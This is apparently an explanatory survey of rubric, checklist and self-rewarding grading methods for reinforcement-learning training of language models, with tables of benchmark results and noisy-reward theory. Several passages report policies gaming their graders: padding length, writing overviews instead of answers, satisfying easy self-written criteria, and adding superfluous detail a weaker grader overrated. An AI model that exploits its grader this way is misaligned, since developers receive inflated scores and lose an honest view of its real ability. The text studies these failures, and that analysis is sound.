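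Adding a constant to every score in the group, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. The two scoring formulas above therefore train the policy identically on these four tours, even though one gives tour A 11/14 and the other 7/10. They differ in their effect only when the cut-off at 0 changes a score.

If all the responses in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. If the scores are nearly tied, small differences can produce large advantages. With scores of 14, 14, 14 and 12, the last response gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others +0.58. If the 2-point difference is due to a grader's oversight, the entire signal from that group is an error.

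### The two founding studies

Two papers from July 2025 established rubrics and checklists as training signals for open-ended tasks. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o-mini graded the responses during training. In the main baseline, the same grader gave each response a mark from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In another baseline, the grader compared the response with a reference answer before marking it.

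On HealthBench, the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than the plain mark. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the gain was 7%. A smaller experiment used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Mark without a rubric | 23.9% |
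| Mark with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Mark with a model-written rubric, no reference | 32.0% |
| Mark with a physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Mark with a model-written rubric based on a reference | 35.9% |

Physicians' rubrics did no better here than rubrics a model had written from reference answers, a much more favourable result for model-written rubrics than RubricBench's. But GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so the policies may partly have learned what this grader accepts. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, which favours policies trained on rubrics. The GPQA-Diamond result is better evidence of a real improvement because those questions have known answers. The gain also depended on the training grader, ranging from 0.1 to 4.7 points in one comparison.

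Viswanathan and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions, and wrote checklists for 130,000 real user requests. A model ten times larger, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, gave each item a score from 0 to 100, and they averaged 25 samples of each score. In early runs, the 7B model sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, so they added an item to every checklist requiring a direct answer without off-topic material. They then trained the 7B model with DPO.

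Their baselines included the same 72-billion-parameter grader without a checklist and Skywork, a leading reward model trained on preference data.

| Training signal | InFoBench | FollowBench, all constraints met | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Same grader, no checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
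| Checklists | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

A language model normally grades these four benchmarks. On IFEval, where programs check the responses, checklist training raised the average from 77.3 to 78.6. Checklists were the only signal that improved the policy on all five tests. But the paper's title overstates the result, because Skywork was slightly ahead on Arena-Hard and far ahead on AlpacaEval, two tests of general conversation.

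Skywork was also much better at predicting which of two responses people prefer. On the reasoning pairs of the benchmark RewardBench, it was right 98.1% of the time, compared with 88.5% for checklist scores. Yet the policy trained with Skywork did worse on the instruction-following tests. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs therefore doesn't reliably predict how useful a training signal will be.

Scoring the checklists took about four days on eight high-end processors. Taking five samples per item instead of 25 cut the time by more than half and kept most of the benefit.

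Later researchers extended rubric rewards to tasks that already had verifiable answers. A checker that looks only at the final answer accepts a correct result reached by faulty reasoning. Chen and colleagues describe rubrics that penalise such reasoning in mathematics. They also report that training a model on a mix of checkable problems and rubric-graded open questions worked better than training it on either kind alone.

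### When lawyers rank better without a rubric

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared itemised scores with direct choices between two responses, which neither founding study had done. It used 30 tasks from commercial legal practice. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three intended levels of quality, using prompts that asked for excellent, good or intermediate depth, precision, completeness and similar qualities. Fifty-one lawyers took part. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with an expert-written rubric or picked the better answer in each of the three possible pairs.

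The team pooled the judgements for each task into a ranking of the three levels and scored each ranking from 1 for the intended order to −1 for the reverse. Rankings from direct choices averaged 0.908, while those from rubric scores averaged 0.150. Direct choices were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes compared with 4.7 for rubric scores.

The difference is much smaller for individual judgements. A lawyer's choice favoured the higher level 66.9% of the time, and rubric scores 54.2%, with ties counted as half. Pooling 11 to 23 choices per comparison cancels many individual errors, so a modest majority becomes a nearly perfect ranking. Pooling cannot do this for rubric scores if the criteria barely separate the levels. In about three-quarters of comparisons on a single criterion, the better and worse answers earned the same points.

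Length explains part of the lawyers' success. The higher-quality answer was longer in 99.3% of pairs. Yang and colleagues therefore generated versions of the weaker answers that were longer than the excellent ones, and asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, length would account for half the drop, or 13.3 points, which is about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. With length balanced, the lawyers would then have picked the excellent answer about 57% of the time. Some of the length effect may be legitimate, since a longer legal answer can cover more exceptions.

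Eight language models also ordered the answers better when choosing between them directly than when using a rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 favoured the higher-level answer in 89.0% of direct choices but only 46.5% of rubric comparisons. Always picking the longer answer would have been right 99.3% of the time, so the 89.0% does not prove that the model recognised better legal work.

Much of GPT-5.4's trouble ranking the answers came from the negative criteria. The points it awarded rose with answer quality, from 9.4 to 9.9 to 10.3, but so did its deductions, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0. The totals were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, so the best answers scored lowest. Without the deductions, excellent answers outscored intermediate ones on 83% of tasks, up from 37%. Removing deductions barely changed the ranking based on the lawyers' own scores. GPT-5.4's deductions may have grown because a longer answer gives a grader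 more to penalise.

The study used only one set of rubrics and defined "quality" by what the prompts produced. It still shows that expert criteria can fail to rank answers that differ mainly in degree. Paramasivam and Rajkumar found the same weakness when automatic graders ranked these answers on single items. A grader can also use a rubric to compare two answers. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, reports that this method matched absolute rubric grading on US exams.

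### Errors among the best responses

Ties between good answers are particularly harmful in training. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the policy that maximises its expected score minus *β* times its distance from the original policy. This ideal policy multiplies each response's original probability by *e*^(*r*/*β*), up to a constant, where *r* is the response's score. Since this factor grows exponentially with *r*, mistakes about the highest-scoring responses matter most.

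Suppose the true quality of the original policy's responses is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a function *f* turns true quality into the grader's score. If the scores are also spread evenly, the trained policy's expected true quality is

∫₀¹ *f*⁻¹(*u*) *e*^(*u*/*β*) d*u* / (*β*(*e*^(1/*β*) − 1))

where *f*⁻¹(*u*) is the true quality of a response with score *u*. With *β* = 0.1, the top tenth of scores carries 63% of the weight in this average, and the bottom half carries less than 1%.

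Suppose a grader ranks the worse half of tours correctly but reverses the order of the better half. It then gives its highest score to a tour of median quality, and as *β* shrinks and optimisation becomes stronger, the policy converges on such tours. If the grader reverses the worse half instead, the best tours keep the highest scores, and the policy converges on them.

The theorem assumes that responses of equal quality always get equal scores. A grader that prefers the more polished of two equally good tours violates this assumption, so the result covers only some of the errors real graders make.

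Zhang and colleagues respond by improving the rubric. Their method (ChaseTail in *Rubrics on Trial*) scores a pool of responses with the current rubric, takes the top two and asks a model what distinguishes them. The model turns the difference into a new or sharper criterion, and the process repeats. In one medical example, two strong responses tied until the model added a requirement for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them met.

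The table shows how often the rubrics picked the better of two responses, with ties counted as wrong, and how well policies trained with those rubrics performed in medicine. "Good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. "Great" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Pro or, in the last row, from a wider set of strong models.

| Responses used to refine the rubric | Accuracy, strong responses | Accuracy, weak responses | Policy's win rate | HealthBench |
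|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 29.1% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 33.5% |
| Four varied great pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

The rubrics were much less accurate on strong responses, and refinement with great pairs helped most there. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, decided which response counted as better, and judged the win rates against Qwen3-8B, so the accuracies and win rates all reflect one model's standards. Scores on HealthBench, which uses physicians' criteria, also rose with great pairs. But the rubric that was most accurate on strong responses did not train the best policy, so accuracy on those responses cannot fully explain policy performance.

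### Criteria written for each pair

*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines itemised criteria with direct comparison. Its grader first lists the differences between two responses, then writes criteria about those differences and gives each a weight *w_k*. It follows a general guide, the "meta-rubric", on which qualities matter and which failures are unacceptable. On each criterion, the grader scores one response against the other, with *v_k* ranging from −2 (much worse) to +2 (much better). A program then computes the weighted average, Σ *w_k v_k* / Σ *w_k*.

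Suppose the grader compares tour A with tour B. Both have rest breaks and avoid steep stairs, so those criteria don't count towards the score. If tour A is much worse (−2) on step-free access, which has weight 3, and slightly better (+1) on its timetable, which has weight 2, its score is (3 × (−2) + 2 × 1)/5 = −0.8. Leaving out what the tours have in common avoids the main problem with the legal rubrics, which used criteria on shared features.

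Jia and colleagues pick one response at random from each GRPO group and compare the others with it, because comparing every pair would take too much computation. A group of 16 then needs 15 comparisons instead of 120. For requirements that a program can check, they add a fixed amount to the score if the response passes and subtract the same amount if it fails.

On four benchmarks of response pairs, the system averaged 89.4% accuracy with Qwen3-235B as the grader, compared with 86.1% for a version that scored each response on its own. It averaged 87.5% when the grader saw both responses but did not list their differences first. The system still depends on human preferences, because the team tuned the meta-rubric on about 2,000 labelled comparisons. With the untuned meta-rubric, accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 90.7% to 85.4%.

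The team also trained the same in-house policy with three different rewards. Across five public tests, it averaged 68.4 with a conventional reward model, 69.4 with separate rubric scores and 71.3 with pairwise criteria. Most of the gain from pairwise criteria over the reward model came from one test, JudgeMark-v2, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. Scores on the other four tests rose by about one point on average, though the EQ-Bench score fell by a point.

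Writing criteria after reading the responses also has drawbacks. The grader may form an impression first and then choose criteria that justify it, whereas RubricBench's experts wrote theirs without seeing either response. Because the criteria change with every pair, a developer cannot review them before training starts. The method has not been tested on the legal tasks that exposed the weakness of fixed rubrics, and *SoK* lists comparisons with a reason for each criterion among the approaches still untested in legal grading.

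## Models that write or apply their own grading criteria

In *Open Rubric System*, one model writes and applies the criteria, and a different model produces the responses. In other methods, the policy (the model being trained) writes the criteria, applies them, or does both. This saves the cost of a stronger grader. Goel and colleagues point out that developers of the most capable models have no stronger grader to use.

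When a policy grades its own outputs, the grader is not independent of the policy. A policy that fails to account for stairs when it plans walking tours will probably also miss them when it grades, and its high scores will then reinforce routes with stairs. Self-preference, which Pombal and colleagues measured on fixed responses, makes this problem worse.

Sharing weights can also help the grader, because what the policy learns about accessible routes may help it grade them. A frozen grader doesn't improve, even though the policy's responses may become harder to judge. But when the grader changes, its standard can drift, so a score of 4 in the third round may not mean what it meant in the first. A rising self-assigned score is therefore weak evidence of improvement.

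### The gap between judging and generating

These methods assume a generation-verification gap, meaning that the responses a model picks are better than the ones it writes on average. A simple case shows what this requires. Suppose a share *q* of a policy's tours are good. When the policy compares a good tour with a bad one, it picks the good one with probability *a*. If it writes two tours and picks one, its choice is good with probability *q*² + 2*q*(1 − *q*)*a*. This exceeds *q* by

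*q*(1 − *q*)(2*a* − 1).

With *q* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.8, the chosen tour is good 65% of the time instead of 50%. There is an improvement whenever *a* is above 0.5, but it shrinks as the tours become nearly all good or nearly all bad. It can also vary by topic. If two tours differ only in their stairs and the model's grades don't take stairs into account, *a* is 0.5 and the loop doesn't improve the tours, but if the model favors the one with more stairs, *a* is below 0.5 and the loop makes them worse.

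Researchers can estimate *a* by checking how often the model's choices match those of people or a stronger grader. The comparison should use the model's own responses, because those contain the mistakes it is most likely to miss.

Goel and colleagues use a frozen copy of the initial policy as the grader. It sees a rubric hidden from the model that writes the plans, which widens its advantage over that model, and it also reads a reference solution. It must list a plan's weaknesses before marking each rubric item, because models small enough for the team to run themselves often graded too leniently.

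In one set of tests, Claude 4 Sonnet judged that a 4-billion-parameter policy satisfied 12.0% of rubric items before training. Training with a grader of the same size raised this to 21.7%. The best version used a 30-billion-parameter grader, trained the policy for longer and gave it more freedom to change, which raised the score to 29.7%. Without the hidden, goal-specific rubric, the score was 20.9%, so about half of the gain depended on that rubric.

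### Self-Rewarding Language Models and its successor

Yuan and colleagues updated the grader along with the policy. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. They kept a model-written evaluation as a grading example only if its scores ranked the responses in the same order as people had.

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
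2. The policy writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The policy grades each response three times on a scale up to 5, and the method averages the scores. The grading prompt awards points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a preference pair, unless their scores are equal.
5. The policy trains on these pairs with DPO, and the updated policy starts the next round as both writer and grader.

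GPT-4 compared the policy's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The policy's win rate was 9.9% before the loop, 15.4% after one pass and 20.4% after two. The policy's agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%.

Most of the grader's improvement came before the loop began. Training on the grading examples raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the two passes together added another 3.0 points. The grader showed signs of levelling off in the last pass. It reproduced people's full ranking no more often than before, and the share of its top-scored responses that people also ranked first fell from 44.3% to 43.2%. The test used responses written by people, so it doesn't show how well the model judged its own.

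The win rate was still rising after these two passes, but the team ran no more and expected the gains to stop eventually. Responses also more than doubled in length, which may explain part of the higher win rate. The model improved less at mathematics, coding and reasoning than at writing and the humanities, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the choice of starting prompts.

This loop trains the model to answer, and its grading improves only as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, a 2024 successor, also trains the grading directly. The model compares pairs of its own evaluations and trains on the ones it prefers. This adds no independent evidence of which evaluations are correct, since the same model chooses between them.

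### Criteria that track correct answers

In later designs, the policy writes the criteria and a separate model does the grading. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents RLCER, a method that grades the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. It uses problems with known answers to decide which criteria to trust.

1. The policy solves the same problem several times.
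2. With a different prompt, the same policy reads the problem and one of its solutions and writes criteria for good reasoning. Each criterion carries positive or negative points.
3. A separate, frozen grader marks every solution on every criterion.
4. The method keeps a criterion only if some solutions meet it and others do not, and if its verdicts have a correlation above 0.2 with the correctness of the final answers.
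5. As a solver, the policy earns +1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus up to 1 point for meeting the surviving criteria. As a criteria writer, it earns the share of its criteria that survive, plus a point for correct formatting. Both rewards update the same weights.

The correct answers are a strong safeguard because the policy cannot change them. But the correlation test is lenient when there are few solutions. If the policy attempts a problem eight times and is right four times, an irrelevant criterion that four of the solutions meet at random has a 24% chance of passing.

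Sheng and colleagues compared RLCER with training on final answers alone, using two model sizes and seven test sets. RLCER scored higher in 11 of the 14 comparisons, tied in one and scored lower in two. The average gain was 1.3 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.9 for the 4-billion-parameter model. On AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition, the larger model's score rose from 34.8% to 37.5%, a gain of less than one problem.

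In another test, the policy received no reward for correct answers and trained only on its own criteria. Its mathematics scores still rose, while random rewards produced no improvement. The correct answers still determined which criteria counted, so this does not show that the model could train itself without an answer key.

Training the policy to write criteria made them more useful. Over time, the criteria correlated more strongly with correct answers and became harder for the policy to satisfy. When the team removed the reward for surviving criteria, the correlation stayed flat and the policy's scores on its own criteria rose, as one would expect from a model that has learned to meet an easy standard.

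### Writing criteria without an answer key

An open-ended request such as the walking tour has no correct answer to check the criteria against. *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses several other checks instead.

1. The policy writes eight responses to a prompt.
2. In a second role, it reads them and writes four sets of new criteria. It also sees a fixed rubric and criteria saved from earlier visits to the prompt.
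3. A frozen copy of the initial policy rejects criteria that contain factual errors, cannot be measured, repeat existing items, are trivial, or reward mere length or an unnecessary style.
4. A separate frozen grader, GPT-OSS-120B, marks all eight responses on the remaining criteria.
5. The method compares the scores from each set with the average scores from the other sets. A set counts only if it distinguishes between responses and has a correlation above 0.2 with the others.
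6. The set that agrees best with the others adds its criteria to a memory of at most ten items per prompt. The method drops saved criteria once all the responses behave as desired.
7. The policy trains in both roles. Its responses earn points on the fixed, saved and new criteria. Its criteria earn points for passing the validity check, separating responses and agreeing with the other sets.

A policy that wrote only easy criteria would earn little in its second role, because such criteria do not distinguish between responses. Agreement among the four sets of criteria is a weaker safeguard, because the same model writes them all and they could all reward long historical notes and ignore stairs. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not establish correctness.

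They compared several sources of criteria for an 8-billion-parameter policy in medicine. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which took no part in training, graded the results.

| Source of new criteria | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric training | 34.2 | 49.3 |
| None, fixed rubric only | 38.9 | 53.0 |
| Separate untrained model of the same size | 39.5 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.3 | 52.9 |
| The policy itself | 45.1 | 53.8 |

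The policy scored higher on HealthBench when trained with its own criteria than with GPT-4.1's. On LLMEval-Med, a Chinese medical test, its own criteria beat a fixed rubric by only 0.8 points, about as much as scores varied between training runs. Without the validity check, the LLMEval-Med score fell to 47.8, below the policy's score before rubric training. The HealthBench score fell only to 43.1, so a developer who checked only HealthBench could have missed most of the damage.

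### Training the rubric writer and the grader in turns

In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train two separate models, neither of which is the policy. Their method, Rubric-ARM, relies on pairs of responses with known preferences.

1. Two copies of Qwen3-8B learn to write rubrics and to grade with them by imitating model-written examples.
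2. With the rubric writer frozen, the grader trains to pick the preferred response. It also earns points for addressing every criterion.
3. With the grader frozen, the rubric writer trains. A rubric earns 1 if it leads the grader to the preferred response and 0 otherwise.
4. The two steps repeat on a new part of the data.

The rubric writer sees only the prompt, so it cannot name the winning response. But the reward depends only on the final choice, so a rubric can receive it even if some of its criteria are wrong or irrelevant.

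Xu and colleagues train the rubric writer and the grader in turns because each would otherwise have to learn from a model that keeps changing. Let *p* be the probability that the grader chooses correctly with a given rubric, and let *u* be the gradient used in a training step, which measures how the model's weights affect the probability of its output. With the rubric fixed, the variance of the grader's updates is *p*(1 − *p*)‖*u*‖². The variance of the rubric writer's updates is the corresponding term averaged over rubrics, plus Var(*pu*), because the grader's success rate differs between rubrics. Xu and colleagues prove that the writer's updates are noisier than the grader's early in training if the writer's gradients are not much smaller, so they train the grader first.

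Across ten tests of graders, Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8. The system in *OpenRubrics*, which trains its rubric writer and grader separately, averaged 70.1, and an untrained Qwen3-8B in both roles averaged 58.9. Training Rubric-ARM's rubric writer before its grader lowered its average to 72.4. Most of that drop came from one test of precise instructions, where the score fell from 41.9 to 24.4, and four of the ten scores rose slightly, so the order matters perhaps less than the averages suggest.

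### Whether errors build up over rounds

A small bias in a model's choices could grow if each round of training uses those choices. Chen, Wang and Qu describe a study of literary translation in which repeated refinement improved fluency and style more than faithfulness to the original, and moved the text closer to the refining model's own style. Wenda Xu and others reported in 2024 that learning from their own outputs can make models more fluent but also increases their preference for their own writing.

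EvoRubric directly counts errors in the criteria. Three people with experience of medical rubrics checked the saved criteria for 20 prompts after each epoch (one pass through the training data). The table gives the share they considered invalid.

| After epoch | With validity check | Without validity check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 12.1% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 24.2% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 33.1% |
| 4 | 5.1% | 39.1% |

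The check kept the share of invalid criteria low, but the share still rose, from 2 out of 185 to 8 out of 157. These counts are small. Over the same period, the share of saved criteria that were valid, distinct and absent from the fixed rubric fell from 89% to 75%.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach a more optimistic result in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. They prove that repeated self-rewarding converges and that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially. But the reward in their proof is log *π_t*(*y*), the log-probability that the current model gives to its own response *y*, rather than a written evaluation like the one Yuan and colleagues used.

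If *λ* is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model, the ideal update is

*π*_{t+1}(*y*) ∝ *π_t*(*y*)^(1 + 1/*λ*).

Each round therefore makes likely responses more likely. Suppose a model writes one of three tours with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and *λ* = 1. The probability of the first tour rises to 0.66 after one round, 0.87 after two and 0.98 after three, whether or not that tour has stairs.

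The theorem covers training on *n* samples per round. Let *y** be the response the model finds most likely after *T* rounds. Up to logarithmic factors, the probability that a random prompt leaves *y** with a probability of at most 1 − *δ* is bounded by

(1/(*γδ*√*n*)) × [1/√*c* + √*κ*₀/(1 + √(*nc*))^((*T*−1)/2)].

Here *κ*₀ is large if the starting model gives low probability to its most likely responses. The constant *c* is the lowest probability that the model gives its most likely response in any round, and *γ* is the smallest gap in log-probability between that response and the second most likely one. The proof assumes that *c* and *γ* stay above zero throughout, and that the model can represent the ideal update. As *T* grows, the term with *κ*₀ goes to zero.

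The bound covers only how confident the model becomes in its favourite response. Fu and colleagues describe the early rounds as self-correction, but their proof includes no measure of correctness, so the model converges on the truth only if its favourite responses are true. The theorem also does little to explain the length growth that Yuan and colleagues saw, because longer responses usually have lower log-probabilities and this reward would tend to discourage them.

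Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether repeated training amplifies a model's traits. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. They gave each model one of seven traits, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, and then trained each generation on text from the one before. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a rise of at least 15 points by the fourth round or later as amplification.

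When each generation started again from the original model and imitated its predecessor's text, the trait usually persisted or faded. In the experiments with documents, the trait grew stronger in only 12 of 270 runs. Most of these runs became less coherent as the trait grew, and one ended up producing almost nothing but emojis.

When training instead continued from the latest weights with DPO, traits grew reliably across a wide range of settings, often while the text remained fairly coherent. The preferred responses came from the previous generation and the rejected ones from the original model. Restarting from the original model in each round mostly removed the effect.

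These experiments had no grader. The newer model's response always counted as the better one, so the direction of the pressure was fixed in advance. A self-grading loop would create the same pressure only if its grader consistently favoured a trait. Yuan and colleagues' loop also used DPO and continued from the latest weights each time. If its grader preferred longer answers, this mechanism would predict the growth in length, though they did not test that explanation.

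Replacing a flawed rubric is not enough by itself, because the trained model can retain bias it learned from that rubric. Restarting training helps only if the developer has kept an earlier version of the model without that bias.

### Whether the gains survive an outside grader

Goel and colleagues scored the same training run with two graders, a frozen copy of the policy and Claude 4 Sonnet. The frozen copy's scores rose steadily throughout. Claude 4 Sonnet's scores also rose at first, but began to diverge from the frozen copy's after about 120 training steps. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the frozen copy, the weaker grader, to score them too highly.

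The team used the version from step 100 and had 25 machine-learning experts, who had no part in the loop, compare its plans with those of the original model. Three experts judged the plans for each of 100 research goals. They preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of judgements and gave them an average score of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original model's.

The experts preferred the trained model's plans only 36% of the time on feasibility and 44% on clarity of execution. The frozen copy had graded the plans as increasingly efficient in cost and effort, while Claude 4 Sonnet graded them as less and less efficient. Even with a rubric hidden from the policy, the grader did not reliably recognize unnecessary work.

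For research goals in medicine and other sciences, the evidence comes from a panel of three stronger models, whose grading showed relative gains of 12–22%. The panel used the same kind of rubric as the training grader, so it could have missed the same requirements. On the machine-learning plans, its preferences agreed only weakly with the experts' (kappa 0.30).

It is less certain that people prefer EvoRubric's answers. Annotators compared its answers to 50 medical prompts with those of a model trained with the untrained criteria writer. They preferred EvoRubric's answer on 21 prompts, the other model's on 14, and neither on the rest. The difference between 21 and 14 could easily be chance. Against a model trained with GPT-4.1's criteria, EvoRubric had 24 wins and 19 losses. Its answers were more concise and relevant but tended to be less complete, and factual accuracy was about equal.

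Tests with fixed answers or program checks tend to show smaller gains than model graders do. Yuan and colleagues doubled their policy's win rate, but its score fell from 35.5% to 31.9% on a set of factual questions and from 60.3% to 57.7% on school mathematics. With Rubric-ARM as the training grader, a policy's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 33.5% to 52.0%, or from 36.2% to 44.0% after a correction for length. Its score on IFEval, which is checked by a program, rose from 77.3 to 80.8.

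Self-graded training can produce gains that other graders and people recognise, but the self-assigned score does not show when those gains stop. Goel and colleagues needed a stronger model's scores to choose step 100 as the stopping point.

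## When a faulty grader still points training in the right direction

The research plans in Goel and colleagues' experiment improved for about 100 training steps, even though the grader overlooked unnecessary work. A grader can therefore make many mistakes and still be useful for training. The number it can make depends largely on whether the mistakes are random or favour particular kinds of response.

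### Random errors

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses the random case. The grader accepts or rejects each response as a whole, and its chance of error depends only on whether the response is truly good or bad. Let TPR and FPR be its true-positive and false-positive rates, and let

*J* = TPR − FPR.

A perfect grader has *J* = 1, and a grader that accepts responses at random has *J* = 0. Suppose the policy writes a bad response to a prompt with probability *p*. The effect of GRPO training on *p* follows in four steps.

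1. The grader accepts a share *q* = TPR − *Jp* of all responses. Rewards are 0 or 1, so their standard deviation is σ(*p*) = √(*q*(1 − *q*)).
2. GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation. Good responses get an average advantage of (TPR − *q*)/σ(*p*) = *Jp*/σ(*p*), and bad ones get (FPR − *q*)/σ(*p*) = −*J*(1 − *p*)/σ(*p*). The gap between them is *J*/σ(*p*).
3. Rad and colleagues reduce the policy to a single adjustable number *z*, with *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)). A small increase in *z* raises the log-probability of a bad response in proportion to 1 − *p* and lowers that of a good response in proportion to *p*. Weighting both effects by how often each kind of response occurs and by its average advantage gives an average change in *z* proportional to −*p*(1 − *p*)*J*/σ(*p*).
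4. A small change in *z* changes *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much. The result is

d*p*/d*t* = −*η* (*J*/σ(*p*)) *p*²(1 − *p*)²,

where *t* is training time and *η* is the learning rate.

Every factor except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* determines the direction of change. If *J* is above zero, the share of bad responses falls towards zero. If *J* is zero, the share drifts at random. If *J* is below zero, the share rises towards one, and the policy loses abilities it had. Change is slow when nearly all responses are good or nearly all are bad, and if the policy never writes a good response, training has none to reinforce.

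Suppose a grader accepts 97.5% of good walking tours and 60% of bad ones, the same rates at which it accepted met and unmet criteria in the earlier example. Then *J* = 0.975 − 0.60 = 0.375, so the policy learns even though the grader accepts most bad tours. As a rule of thumb, Rad and colleagues expect training to take 1/*J* times as long, or about 2.7 times here. The full equation gives 3.1 times when 80% of tours are bad and 2.0 times when 20% are.

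Random errors can also distort the weights in a rubric. If criterion *j* has weight *w_j* and its own value *J_j*, meeting it raises the expected score in proportion to *w_j J_j*. Rest breaks with a weight of 5 and a *J* of 0.2 count for 1.0, while a timetable with a weight of 2 and a *J* of 0.9 counts for 1.8. Training therefore rewards the timetable more, although the developer gave rest breaks more weight.

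### How well the prediction holds

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and flipped test results at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 separate problems on its first attempt. The table gives averages over five runs of 1,410 steps each. The false-negative rate is the share of correct programs that the noisy grader rejected.

| *J* | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
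|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Learning clearly changes direction when *J* crosses zero. The title refers to a stronger claim, that noise with *J* above zero affects the rate of learning but not its fate, or final result. The experiment does not test this, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped.

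At *J* = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to how fast errors disappear late in training, but their formulas for that stage favour the grader with no false negatives. The equation for *p* gives a better explanation. With 87% of responses bad, σ(*p*) is 0.19 if all the grader's errors are false negatives and 0.44 if they are all false positives, so learning is 2.3 times as fast with false negatives. Learning is faster with false positives once fewer than half of the responses are bad. False positives should therefore do the most harm on hard prompts. They also did more harm than false negatives in noise tests on mathematics in *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), where a 10% false-positive rate lowered a small model's average score from 48.4 to 46.8 and a 10% false-negative rate lowered it to 47.8.

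The theory changes when training includes the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that with this penalty, random grading errors lead to a strictly worse final policy, however long training lasts. The loss can be tiny if the penalty is weak. In the paper's formula, a policy that starts with 20% good tours and trains with the grader above ends at about 68% when the penalty strength *β* is 0.5, but above 99.9% when *β* is 0.1.

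The effect of grading errors also depends on how they are grouped. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short programming tasks. In their main experiment, they sometimes inverted every test result for a whole group of responses. This reverses every advantage in the group, so if it happens with probability *e*, the expected advantages are 1 − 2*e* times the correct ones. With *e* at 20%, the policy's score stayed within 1 point of the 89.0% it reached with correct tests, although the uncertainty allows a loss of about 3 points. Inverting the results for 10% of individual responses, or 10% of individual test results, lowered the best score by 4 to 5 points. Individual errors change the ranking within a group, as when one false credit made tour A the most strongly reinforced of four tours.

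Some results do not fit the theory. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes one in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although *J* was 0.4. In another, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers still disagree about why Qwen improved. One explanation is that it had seen the test problems before, since it could reconstruct more than half of them from their opening words.

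### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows a grader's error rates, training can compensate for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two corrections. Their backward correction replaces the observed reward *r*, which is 0 or 1, with

(*r* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

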